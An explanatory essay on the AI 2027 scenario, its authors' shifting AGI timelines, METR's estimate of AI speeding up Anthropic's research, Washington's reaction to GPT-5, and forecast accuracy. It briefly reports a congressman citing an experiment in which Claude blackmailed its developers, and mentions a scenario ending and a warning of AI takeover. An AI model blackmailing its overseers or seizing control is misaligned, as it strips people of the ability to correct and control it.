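The team first wrote the "race" ending, in which superintelligence destroys humanity. They then added the "slowdown" ending to show a more hopeful outcome from roughly the same start, though in it a few people end up with enormous power.

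In the part of AI 2027 set in late 2025, OpenBrain has a model, Agent-1, trained with 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP, 200 times as much as GPT-4. That is about eight times the largest training run Epoch AI knows of even now.

Kokotajlo and his colleagues said they were aiming for accuracy and that the scenario was a forecast, not a recommendation. Kokotajlo had some credibility as a forecaster because in a 2021 scenario he had predicted models that reason step by step, American limits on chip exports and $100 million training runs, though he also got many things wrong.

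Kokotajlo and his co-authors gave 2027 as the most likely year for AGI, but their medians were somewhat later. A note near the top of the *AI 2027* page now explains this, but it dates from November 2025, more than seven months after publication. Kokotajlo's own estimate had already moved later by May, when he told Douthat that he was guessing "more like 2028" (Douthat, 2025, *An Interview with the Herald of the Apocalypse*).

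### The curve behind the story

The technical dispute was mostly about how to extrapolate METR's time horizons. Kokotajlo and Lifland thought each doubling might come faster than the last, which would make growth superexponential. One argument for this is that a person who can manage a one-year project can probably manage a two-year one, whereas going from one minute to two may require a new skill.

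The problem is that the forecast depends heavily on this assumption. Suppose the first doubling takes five months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before. Any number of doublings then fits within 50 months, so the horizon becomes infinite in just over four years. The table compares this with steady growth.

| Doublings needed | Steady, 5 months each | Each 10% faster than the last |
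|---|---|---|
| 11 | 55 months | 34 months |
| 21 (today's horizon is a thousand times shorter) | 105 months | 45 months |

On the accelerating curve, assuming today's AI is a thousand times worse delays the predicted date by less than a year. Because the forecast changes so little with its main measurement, it depends mostly on the forecaster's belief about the shape of the curve.

The graph that accompanied the forecast also mistakenly showed a curve that did not match the model. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) acknowledged the error and compared progress with both the model and the published curve. METR's time horizons at 80% success had grown 1.04 times as fast as in a central run of the model, but only 0.66 times as fast as in the published curve.

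The team accepted much of the criticism on the larger point. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) called the reliance on time horizons a "huge" weakness. People disagreed strongly about whether growth would be superexponential, which led to vastly different predictions, and it was unclear whether an AI with any finite time horizon could replace programmers.

They therefore added two other methods, one based on AI companies' revenue and one on "uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up programmers at those companies. The simple version of the uplift method assumes that uplift minus 1 doubles at a steady rate. Kokotajlo estimated an uplift of 2 in August 2026 and a doubling time of five months, and he estimated that full automation requires an uplift of 20. Uplift minus 1 must therefore grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, so the method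 predicts full automation in May 2028.

All three methods gave similar dates, which Lifland and colleagues found somewhat encouraging. But today's uplift from AI is hard to measure. A METR study estimated it at 1.04 to 1.2, which is probably too low because people who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. Anthropic's employees reported an average of 4. With Kokotajlo's other numbers unchanged, full automation would arrive in spring 2030 for an uplift of 1.04 and in September 2027 for an uplift of 4.

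### Readers, including the vice president

In their introduction to an *80,000 Hours* podcast interview with Kokotajlo, Rodriguez and Cox (2026) write that millions of people have read *AI 2027*, but they don't give a source. The scenario's website also offers audio and video versions, so many people may know the story without having read it. Yoshua Bengio, one of the most prominent AI researchers, recommended the scenario for raising important questions, but added that "nobody has a crystal ball".

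Douthat said that reading AI 2027 gave him about two hours of dark thoughts before his job and children took over his attention. He also doubted that events would move as fast as the later chapters describe. Even if a superintelligence designed a perfect robot plumber, he expected it to take five to ten years to build factories full of them, because people would still control land and supply chains. Kokotajlo thought governments would remove such obstacles for fear of falling behind China.

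Later that month Douthat interviewed JD Vance in Rome (Douthat 2025, *JD Vance on His Faith and Trump’s Most Controversial Policies*), and the vice president mentioned that he had read "the paper of the guy that you had on". The rest of the interview suggests that the paper had not persuaded him that a sudden transformation was near. Vance expected AI mostly to make workers more productive, and said that there were more bank tellers than when the cash machine appeared. When Douthat suggested that this implied fairly slow change, Vance agreed. He worried more about teenagers forming attachments to chatbots and about the collapse of cybersecurity.

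Douthat then asked whether the American government could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control. Vance said he didn't know. He feared that if the United States paused and China did not, Americans might find themselves "enslaved to PRC-mediated AI". He hoped the new pope would provide the moral leadership that he thought the American government could not.

People who wanted a pause disagreed about whether this was good news. One critic argued that *AI 2027* had failed completely if it was meant to make the White House take a pause seriously. The critic thought policymakers would reject a pause every time if told to choose between pausing and beating China, and that anyone who wanted to turn them against regulation would offer them exactly that choice.

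A defender replied that Washington had already seen new technologies as a contest with China for more than a decade when the scenario appeared. Given that history, the defender found it remarkable that a vice president would consider a pause possible and sensibly ask whether China would stop too.

The remark is weak evidence for either view. Vance discussed a pause because Douthat asked about one, and "I don't know" is what a politician might say about any hypothetical emergency. But the critic has a point about the story. Kokotajlo had told Douthat that a country that held back its superintelligence while its rival deployed one would be completely outclassed within about a year. He was explaining why governments would race towards disaster, but a reader who cares most about national power can take his explanation as a reason to race.

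### Later, then earlier

The team's dates are easy to confuse because they refer to different milestones. An "automated coder" is AI so good that a leading company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for programming. A "superhuman AI researcher" is AI so good at research that a company would rather rely on it alone than have the world's best human researchers working without AI. "Top-expert-dominating AI" outperforms top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, and superintelligence comes after that.

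| Forecast made | Milestone | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | AGI | 2027 as most likely year, median later | The same |
| May 2025 | Events of the scenario | About 2028 | |
| Around January 2026 | Automated coder | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Automated coder | Mid 2028 | Mid 2030 |
| August 2026 | Automated coder | November 2027 | January 2030 |
| August 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | End of 2028 | |
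| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | 2027 | 2027 |

In January 2026, newspapers reported that the forecast dates had moved back to the early 2030s for AI that could program by itself and to 2034 for superintelligence. The Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity* attributed the change to Kokotajlo, saying he had "rolled back his timeline for AI doom". But the early 2030s date matched Lifland's view, while Kokotajlo's median for an automated coder was late 2029.

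Within three months, the dates began to move earlier again. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) gave several reasons, mainly that METR's time horizons were growing faster than they had expected. Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4. Claude Opus 4.6 also impressed him enough that he lowered the time horizon he thought an automated coder would need at 80% success, from three years of work to one.

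Together, those two changes shift the projected date by two years. If the horizon at 80% success was two hours in February 2026 and a working year is 2,000 hours, reaching a three-year horizon takes 11.6 doublings, which at 5.5 months each would end in mid-2031. Reaching a one-year horizon takes ten doublings, which at 4 months each would end in mid-2029. The doubling time is a measurement, while the required horizon is a judgement about what programmers do. Kokotajlo's published dates were earlier than both results, partly because he expected growth to speed up.

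The ranges around the August medians were wide. Kokotajlo's middle 80% for an automated coder ran from January 2027 to April 2030, while Lifland's ran from June 2027 to October 2070. Their colleague Brendan Halstead had a median of January 2029 and a range that reached 2050. All three assumed that companies would go as fast as the technology allowed.

On 10 November the team published a much bigger change in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026). All of them now thought a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027 unless someone deliberately slowed development. They gave a 35 to 65% chance that top-expert-dominating AI would arrive before 2028. The largest reason for the change was a report METR had published five days earlier.

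### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

Between August and October 2026, a few METR researchers examined Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about fifteen employees to find out whether AI was speeding up the company's research. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR took no payment, though Anthropic let METR use its models for free.

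The published evidence comes mostly from Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's capabilities index, which combines many tests into one score. Since October 2025 the score had risen 1.9 times as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other ways of analysing the same data gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9. Including other companies' models reduced the estimate to 1.4. Overall, METR judged that the true figure could be nearer 1.3 or 3.

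METR then guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. If progress is 1.9 times as fast and AI supplies 80% of the extra 0.9, AI alone makes progress about 1.7 times as fast, the figure Lifland and colleagues used. With the 1.4 estimate, the same calculation gives about 1.3, which would not have been surprising. Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of 1.15 to 1.3 this year, according to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

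Outsiders cannot check the strongest evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR's researchers found most informative, saying it could help competitors. METR added that much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations. The public data on Anthropic's released models would also fit a single jump when Claude Mythos arrived, followed by growth at the old rate. Mowshowitz argues that results from unreleased models rule this out, but those results came from Anthropic.

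Anthropic's motives appear mixed. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that the company was preparing to sell shares to the public, and investors like rapid progress. But its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called in September for the industry to slow down.

*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) explains why a doubling of overall progress would be so important. Ajeya Cotra, who did not work on the report or see the redacted parts, starts from the fact that researchers improve algorithms, which are only part of effective compute. If hardware and algorithms each normally contribute half an order of magnitude a year, doubling the total while hardware's contribution stays the same requires algorithms to contribute one and a half orders of magnitude, three times as much. Researchers also need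 computers for their experiments. If labour and experiments matter equally, tripling the rate of discovery with the same computers takes nine times as much labour, because output grows with the square root of labour.

Cotra allowed for uncertainty at each step and got a range of four to nine, then raised the figure to about ten because faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner. Anthropic's staff informally reported a speed-up of about twelve, which is surprisingly close. But Greenblatt's private estimate for research labour, which Lifland and colleagues cited in August, was 1.7. Either researchers became several times more productive within months or at least one of these estimates is badly wrong.

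The AI Futures Project's own model had given less than a 4% chance to a 1.7-fold speed-up by November, even with Kokotajlo's settings, which were the team's most aggressive. This may mean that the model predicted progress that was too slow, or that the measurement is too high. The team mostly blamed the model. They kept only the simulated futures that matched METR's figure, and the median date for a superhuman AI researcher in those was February 2027. Simpler extrapolations gave dates from July 2027 to the middle of 2028.

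These results are less independent than they look, because several use Anthropic's test scores, its employees' estimates of their own productivity or its records of how much research AI does. A company-wide tendency to overestimate AI's contribution would therefore shift most of the forecast dates earlier. Lifland and colleagues acknowledged that they had published in a hurry and might have made modelling errors, but thought these were very unlikely to change the main conclusion.

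Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, discussed the same limits and still considered the central finding significant, particularly because METR saw no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year. That seems right, since even 1.3 would mean that AI was already measurably speeding up AI research, though it would not justify much confidence in a date as close as 2027.

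### Behind schedule and ahead of it

In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo graded the scenario's predictions for 2025. They found that measurable quantities were progressing at about 65% of the forecast pace. New data raised this estimate to roughly 75% by July, and in August the team put it at 70 to 90%.

AI 2027's specific predictions had mixed results. It predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a software-engineering test, would rise from 72% to 85% by the middle of 2025, but the best score reached only 74.5%. OpenAI's annualized revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly above the forecast of $18 billion, while its valuation reached $500 billion four months later than predicted. Lifland and Kokotajlo judged most of the descriptive predictions to be on schedule. Those are easier to meet, since few people would dispute that AI agents in 2025 were "impressive in theory" but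 unreliable.

AI 2027 places the rise from automated programming to superintelligence in 2027, between 21 and 33 months after publication. At 65% of the scenario's pace, this period would fall between 32 and 51 months after publication, or from the end of 2027 to the middle of 2029. At 75%, it would run from August 2027 to the end of 2028. Lifland and Kokotajlo thought the true dates would be somewhat later, because they expected computing power and staff to grow more slowly.

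The result also depends on how the predictions are averaged. The forecasters grouped related predictions before averaging them. Counting each prediction separately would have given a mean pace of 75% and a median of 84%. To their credit, they considered this a worse measure even though it made their forecast look better, but forecasters who grade their own work still have many such choices to make.

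In February they listed AI's contribution to research among the things that were behind schedule. By November, according to METR's figures, it was five months ahead of schedule. Both judgements could be correct, because most of the February grades concerned test scores and money, and AI could have begun to speed up research only later. But AI's contribution to research matters most to the scenario's ending and is also the hardest part to observe from outside.

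### Two kinds of headline

The headline about the January delay connected a later date for automated programming to the "possible destruction of humanity". The November reversal led to a similar leap in the other direction when *‘I was seriously wrong’* (Croxton, 2026), a story for the military news site Defense One, ran under a headline saying that superintelligent AI could arrive as soon as next year. The team's main forecast for 2027 was a superhuman AI researcher. Superintelligence might follow quickly, and Cotra thought a naive extrapolation implied it within a year, but that is a further prediction with its own uncertainties.

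The January story was a simple one about a single expert who had pushed back his forecast, and it suggested that a prediction of doom had begun to fail. In April, Kokotajlo brought his median date forward by more than a year, which anyone who remembered only the delay would have missed. The reversal involved more people. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) collected reactions from many sceptics, as well as Paul Christiano's warning that AI might take over within six to twelve months.

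Forecasters can change their dates and still be forecasting well. Those who expect to move to a later date should do so at once, so good revisions should be hard to predict and go in both directions, as Kokotajlo's did. The April update appeared under the line "We told you we'd be updating in both directions!" and listed its reasons, so readers could reject, say, the lower horizon requirement and work out their own date. The changes also look smaller next to the published ranges. Kokotajlo's move from mid 2028 to November 2027 is small compared with a range of more than three years.

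Most people never see the ranges, and they may mistake the uncertainty for incompetence, as laypeople often do with experts. Opponents can quote whichever date suits them, and American officials had already treated longer timelines as proof that AGI was not close. The change of milestone between August and November also made the dates harder to compare. A reader could easily compare Kokotajlo's November 2027 date for an automated coder with the 2027 date for a superhuman researcher and conclude that almost nothing had changed.

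Frequent revision therefore probably builds trust among people who follow the reasons but loses it among those who see only headlines. Putting a year in the title made that loss worse. The team could have reduced it by reporting the same milestone and its range in each update before introducing any new milestones.

### AI 2040

The team's next scenario, *AI 2040: Plan A*, published in July 2026, is a proposal rather than a forecast. In it, the United States and China agree to slow down, and superintelligence arrives in 2040 because they have chosen to wait. Axios' *First look* presented the scenario as the group's prescription after its earlier warning.

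Kokotajlo described four principles to Rodriguez. Countries should gain time by banning intelligence explosions. Companies should publish how they train their models and what happens in their research. AI should spread widely, so that no company or government has a monopoly. The deal should be reversible, with countries destroying the data centres they built under it if it collapses. Otherwise they would resume the race with ten or a hundred times as much computing power, and the intelligence explosion would be faster.

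The plan is meant to answer Vance's question about China. About 99% of AI-relevant computing power is in large data centres that governments could declare and inspect, according to the summary by Rodriguez and Cox. Verification equipment would add 0.1 to 1% to the cost of a new data centre. Kokotajlo also came to think the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to do the same. Much Chinese progress builds on American progress, so slowing American progress would also slow China's. If that is true, the United States would lose less of its lead in a pause than Vance feared.

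Change would be very fast even with the slowdown. AI would match top experts in the mid-2030s, and development would then pause at that level while researchers worked on controlling anything smarter. The economy would roughly double every year, and only 8% of Americans would still have paid work. Kokotajlo thought there was about a 15% chance of total catastrophe even if governments carried out the plan, but he considered every alternative worse.

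Kokotajlo and his co-authors put the chance of something like Plan A happening at 5 to 20%. Axios pointed to the obstacles of a gridlocked Congress, tension with China and an administration that had only just come round to AI safety. Kokotajlo replied that it was still worth recommending what would be good, even to an audience that was "probably not going to listen".

The timetable soon became a problem too. In the July interview, Rodriguez asked Kokotajlo to imagine a president deciding on the deal in 2028 or 2029. In November, the team forecast that companies would probably have a superhuman AI researcher before then. Lifland and colleagues now want the industry to pause first and an international agreement to follow.

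## The GPT-5 backlash in Washington and how the forecasts scored

At a congressional hearing in June 2025, a month after Vance mentioned *AI 2027*, other politicians also seemed to take seriously the idea that AGI might arrive soon. Transformer's *Washington is waking up to AGI* quotes several members of the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party. Raja Krishnamoorthi, its senior Democrat, was working on an AGI Safety Act that would require AGI to follow human values and the laws that apply to people. Jill Tokuda asked whether China, Russia or the United States might lose control of AGI. Dusty Johnson, a Republican, suspected that the testimony had "scared the hell out of many of these committee members".

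One witness was Mark Beall, a former Pentagon official who works for the AI Policy Network, an advocacy group. He thought the United States could win its commercial and military race with China, but that countries could only hope to survive a race to superintelligence. He wanted narrow talks with Beijing that might lead to a treaty, which Aschenbrenner had considered too easy to break.

None of the remarks Transformer quotes includes a date or a trend line. Neal Dunn mentioned an experiment in which Anthropic's Claude blackmailed its developers. Nathaniel Moran asked about AI that automates AI research, the turning point of *AI 2027*, but he could have picked up the idea from many places. The hearing didn't change policy either. In the same week, a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws was advancing through the Senate with heavy support from the tech industry. Senators dropped it on 1 July.

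### A disappointing product

OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August. Transformer's *GPT-5’s botched launch has serious consequences* blames the poor reception mostly on the launch and the name. The software that chose which version of the model answered was broken, users ran into tight limits, and many disliked the model's new personality. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, admitted the company had "totally screwed up some things". People also expected a new GPT number to mean a much larger model trained with far more compute, but GPT-5 was a refinement that OpenAI might once have called 4.5.

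How big an advance GPT-5 seemed also depended on which earlier model it was compared with. OpenAI had released only one intermediate model between GPT-3 and GPT-4, so GPT-4 looked like a leap. Between GPT-4 and GPT-5 it released GPT-4o, o1 and o3, and its competitors sometimes took the lead. Zvi Mowshowitz (2025) pointed out in *Yes, AI Continues To Make Rapid Progress, Including Towards AGI* that GPT-5 was a small improvement on o3 but a very large one on GPT-4.

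### What David Sacks thought had gone wrong with the forecasts

Two days after the launch, David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, wrote on X that "the Doomer narratives were wrong". Marginal Revolution's *David Sacks is correct* reprints the post. Sacks said those narratives were based on a "rapid take-off", in which the leading model would improve itself, leave its rivals behind and quickly become a godlike superintelligence.

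That is a fair, if unsympathetic, summary of one route in Bostrom's book and of the plot of *AI 2027*. But *AI 2027* places the take-off in 2027, and Bostrom gave no date. Neither predicted that one company would be far ahead by August 2025, so the lack of one that month could not refute them.

Sacks's main evidence was that the leading models had similar scores and that companies kept overtaking one another. This counts against the idea that a small lead quickly becomes a permanent one, but similar scores don't show whether the companies are all improving slowly or quickly. Sacks also expected open models to play a major role, because they offered 80 to 90% of the capability at 10 to 20% of the cost. He was more accurate here than Aschenbrenner, who had expected open models to fall far behind.

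Sacks also thought that models were specialising in areas such as coding and mathematics, and that this made a single all-knowing system less likely. This is a weak argument against a take-off. In *AI 2027*, the take-off begins when a company's AI becomes good at programming, so a company that concentrated on coding was following the scenario fairly closely.

Sacks had a stronger case about what models couldn't yet do. They didn't set their own objectives, they needed careful prompting, and people had to check their work. He concluded that predictions of apocalyptic job losses were "as overhyped as AGI itself". This was a reasonable description of 2025, and no large effect on employment has appeared since. It was much weaker as a forecast about AGI, since by November 2026 the best public models had time horizons about twelve times as long as GPT-5's.

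Sacks acknowledged that the race was "highly dynamic so this could change", and Axios' *David Sacks' "Goldilocks" scenario* reported the caveat along with the claim. His colleague Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, was less careful, writing that the notion of imminent AGI had been "a distraction and harmful and now effectively proven wrong".

### Whether one launch could prove it

Krishnan did not say what "imminent" meant. Mowshowitz thought the claim was reasonable if "imminent" meant within six months or perhaps a year, because GPT-5 gave some indication of what OpenAI had ready. If it meant years instead of decades, the meaning that matters for policy, one ordinary product could not settle the question. Mowshowitz compared Krishnan to someone who hears in 1906 that the risk of a great war is growing and decides in 1911 that the warning was a false alarm.

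A commentator who posts as Prinz argued that the supposed disproof depended on a name, since OpenAI could have called o3 "GPT-5" four months earlier, or waited four months and given the name to the experimental model that had just reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Rob Miles, who makes videos about AI safety, found the argument over GPT-5 confusing. He thought OpenAI had overhyped a good model that was roughly in line with the existing trend. He added that the trend was "pretty nuts" and that the world would change radically if it continued. GPT-5's time horizon on METR's chart was slightly above the original seven-month line, which supported his view that the model was roughly on trend.

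Some people with no policy to defend agreed with the White House. The economist Tyler Cowen, who reprinted Sacks's post on Marginal Revolution, liked GPT-5 but thought it counted against the most extreme scenarios, both utopian and destructive. Thane Ruthenis, replying to Mowshowitz on LessWrong, had spent months using leading models for mathematics and programming and was surer than ever that language models would not become AGI. Ruthenis still gave about a 20% chance that language models would transform or destroy the world, so policymakers can conclude little from the judgment that a model isn't AGI.

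A disappointing launch is still evidence against AGI arriving soon. Suppose an official thought AGI had a 20% chance of arriving within three years, and that a launch this dull was half as likely if AGI was that close as it would be otherwise. The official should lower the estimate to 11%. To lower it to 1%, the launch would have to be about 25 times less likely if AGI was that close. Since GPT-5 was on trend, even a factor of two overstates how much the launch supports Krishnan's view.

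Ryan Greenblatt, whom Mowshowitz quotes, thought such changes should make little difference to what people do, because a median forecast of six years and one of fifteen both justify strong action now. He thought a rise from 20% to 50% in the chance that AI research becomes fully automated within three years would matter much more.

### A new argument for an old policy

Transformer feared that policymakers would now see less reason to prepare for AGI and that people like Sacks would have "a false sense of security". In the same weeks, President Trump agreed to let Nvidia and AMD sell AI chips to China in return for 15% of the sales, and said he might allow a weakened version of Nvidia's best chip. Someone who expected AGI within a few years would probably think this was a bad deal. But White House technology staff reportedly hadn't vetted the 15% arrangement, so their opinion of GPT-5 is unlikely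 to explain it.

The order of events also counts against the launch as a cause. The administration published its AI Action Plan, which removed many of the previous government's rules, on 23 July, two weeks before GPT-5 came out. A December order that weakened state AI laws continued the same policy. Defending that policy in Davos in January 2026, Sacks said that a "fit of pessimism" and 1,200 different state laws could make the United States lose the AI race (Bove, 2026, *America could ‘lose the AI race’ because of too much ‘pessimism’*). His arguments were about China and regulation, and he could have made them just as easily if GPT-5 had been a great success.

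The launch therefore seems to have given officials an argument for positions they already held. It may also have influenced undecided people, but none of the commentators named anyone who favoured preparing for AGI in July and dropped that position in August, which would be the best evidence of such influence.

### Eighteen months of forecasts

The officials had inferred from GPT-5 that forecasters were expecting too much. In October 2026, Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, reached the opposite conclusion in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd 2026), which compared several groups' forecasts with what had happened. Superforecasters (people with an exceptional record in forecasting tournaments) and the general public underestimated progress most. AI experts underestimated it less. Only the leaders of AI companies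 were mostly too optimistic, and only slightly.

Many of the forecasts came from the Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which regularly surveys more than 330 experts and 60 superforecasters. Todd joined the panel in August 2025. The table also includes two results from Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, which graded 421 volunteers' answers to a survey about the coming year. FrontierMath consists of extremely hard mathematics problems with answers a computer can check, and LiveCodeBench Pro tests programming.

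| Measure | Forecaster | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score | Todd | 32% by end of 2026, 97% in 2030 | 40% at end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| FrontierMath score | 421 volunteers | 40% by end of 2025 | 40.7% |
| LiveCodeBench Pro score | Todd | 23% by end of 2026 | 53% by end of 2025 |
| METR time horizon at 80% success | Most forecasters | 3 hours by end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
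| METR time horizon at 80% success | Todd | 6 hours by end of 2026 | On track in October |
| Annualised revenue, OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters | $90 billion by end of 2026 | $100 billion by July |
| Annualised revenue, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | 421 volunteers | $16 billion by end of 2025 | $30.4 billion |
| Annualised revenue, largest AI company | *AI 2027* | $38 billion in September 2026 | About $65 billion |

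Todd traced his errors to two habits. In early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster progress that began in 2024 would last, so he often placed his forecasts halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also thought about test scores in percentage points when he should have thought in multiples. If a score has just risen from 2% to 4% in six months, adding two points every six months gives 12% after two more years, while doubling every six months gives 64%. The doubling has to slow down as the score approaches 100%, but by then the forecast based on adding points is far too low.

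An earlier tournament offers some support for following the trend, but no reason to trust a trend line that runs all the way to AGI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* found that superforecasters and experts who made forecasts in 2022 were about equally accurate, and both did much better than educated members of the public. But individuals in neither group beat a formula that extended the current trend. A formula that assumed no change did just as well, partly because many of the questions were about things that change slowly or rare events that never happened.

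### A prize problem and its small print

The largest miss was in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey, AI researchers' median date for AI solving a long-standing mathematical problem, such as one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, was about 2054. AI solved the Millennium Prize problem on the equations of fluid flow in September 2026, about 28 years earlier.

The survey's site, AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, says all the respondents had published in leading AI venues. Researchers in the 2023 edition gave a similar date. They expected such a solution to take 27 years, which means about 2050, according to VentureBeat's *Survey says there’s a 50% chance AI beats humans at all tasks*. They also thought AI would need 22 years to prove theorems fit for the top mathematics journals.

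The expert panel's forecasts look less bad on closer inspection. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) reports that between 18 August and 15 September 2025, just after GPT-5's launch, 277 experts and 58 superforecasters estimated the chance that AI would "solve or substantially assist in solving" a Millennium Prize problem. The median for 2030 was 20.4% among experts and 20.5% among superforecasters. The institute's report, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), gives 60% for 2040.

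In the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, Dan Mayland explains that a Millennium Prize Problem counts as solved only when the Clay Mathematics Institute says so. Clay waits at least two years after publication and requires general acceptance among mathematicians. The process took seven years for the Poincaré conjecture, the only problem Clay had already recognised as solved.

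A solution from September 2026 therefore cannot count before September 2028, and at the Poincaré pace it would count in 2033. The 2027 question will resolve "no" even though AI solved the problem in 2026. Todd calls his own 7% chance by December 2027 "woefully off". It was much too low as a forecast of when AI would solve the problem, but too high under the panel's rules. Mayland had noticed the rule and gave 2%. Some of the panel's 20% for 2030 may also reflect how long Clay takes to recognize a solution, so it is hard to compare with the researchers' 2054.

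Mayland gave a 40% probability for 2030, twice the panel's median. The largest influence was a remark by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who said in early 2025 that his company might be a year and a half from solving one of the problems. Mayland had to decide whether Hassabis was serious or exaggerating, and suspected that other panellists had never seen the remark. Hassabis's estimate was off by only a few months, although OpenAI solved one first. In July 2025, Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, also foresaw rapid progress in mathematics, a forecast Gary Marcus dismissed as "pure fantasy".

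### How far to trust the scores

As a rule of thumb, Todd suggests that whatever company leaders say will happen in six months will probably take six to eighteen. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), a site that tracks well-known predictions, is harsher. By September, only one of the five predictions it had settled had come true. Three of the four misses came from heads of AI companies, including Elon Musk's forecast that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025 and Altman's forecast that AI agents would join the workforce that year. But the site deliberately collects the most attention-grabbing predictions, and five is a tiny sample.

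Another miss was a March 2025 forecast by Anthropic's Dario Amodei that AI would write 90% of code within three to six months. By that September, Mowshowitz estimated, AI was generating about 40% of code and 20 to 25% of what companies put into use. Amodei was wrong about the economy as a whole, but a reader objected that he might have meant code at Anthropic. If so, Todd's rule works well, because Anthropic reported in an October 2026 securities filing that Claude wrote more than 90% of the company's code in September 2026, eighteen months after the forecast.

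"Almost everyone" in Todd's title is too strong. The 421 volunteers' forecasts were nearly exact on FrontierMath and on a test of machine-learning research, too low on cybersecurity and on using a computer, and too high on SWE-bench Verified, where they expected 88% and the best model scored 80.9%. The volunteers were hardly typical, since the organisers recruited them mainly through X and a newsletter about AI, and half expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030. Those who gave later dates for such machines predicted the year's results slightly better, but the difference was not statistically significant, so predicting next year's test scores well does not seem to depend on having the right date for AGI.

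Todd was also partly grading himself. His March 2025 numbers were not formal forecasts, and he decided afterwards that about three had been on track and three or four had been too slow. Of the forecasts he made for the panel, three fell within his range and two were much too low. His forecast that the leading companies' revenue would reach $225 billion by the end of 2026 may prove too high. The panel has also made mistakes. A comment on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* thanks the institute for revising its report after readers found an error in how it had framed one question.

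Several of the misses probably have one cause. If AI improves faster than expected for a year, forecasts about mathematics, programming and time horizons will all be too low, so counting them separately overstates the number of independent failures. Many of the misses also involve benchmarks, which companies train their models to do well on.

Most forecasters correctly expected AI to have little effect on GDP or employment by now, but it assisted with 5.7% of work tasks at the end of 2025, when most had expected 4%. Revenue is the best evidence that the surprise went beyond test scores, because it reflects what customers are willing to pay for. The combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI grew about 4.8-fold in 2025, faster than even the volunteers who expected AGI very early had predicted. So Sacks and Krishnan misjudged the pace of progress, though Sacks has so far been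 right about jobs.

### What lawmakers wanted by the end of 2026

Congress became much more worried about AI after the summer of GPT-5. *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (Office of Rep. Dave Min, 2026) describes an April 2026 roundtable where members of both parties described their fears. Eli Crane, a Republican and former Navy SEAL, asked whether the country might be "simultaneously engineering our own destruction". Maxwell Frost, a Democrat, imagined a house on fire in ten years because Congress had failed to act. Many members brought up Claude Mythos, which Anthropic had released only to selected customers because it was so good at breaking into secure systems. Mythos, which companies and governments had to defend against, seems to have frightened them more than any forecast.

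The first serious bills were cautious. In June, Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, circulated a draft that would have overridden state AI laws for three years. A safety group complained that it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). In July, Obernolte and Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act with Scott Franklin, another Republican. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) reports that the sponsors wanted uniform national rules instead of a patchwork of state ones. It quotes Obernolte, who said AI was "advancing rapidly" and regulation had to keep pace without harming American innovation, and Franklin, who stressed that the bill would cover only a handful of companies.

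Concern about AI did not quickly lead to new laws. By September, there were dozens of AI bills in the two chambers (Bullis, 2026, *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*). Eleven had cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, were pressing congressional leaders for a vote on theirs (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*).

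By early December, three stronger proposals were under consideration. Each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws. The table gives the main differences, as Hashim and colleagues describe them.

| Proposal | Sponsors | Who would test models | Main requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Trahan | Independent organisations | No binding federal safety standards |
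| MONITOR Act | Senator Adam Schiff | Independent organisations | Government approval before release |
| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy | Government evaluators inside the companies | Federal safety standards, and liability when models harm third parties |

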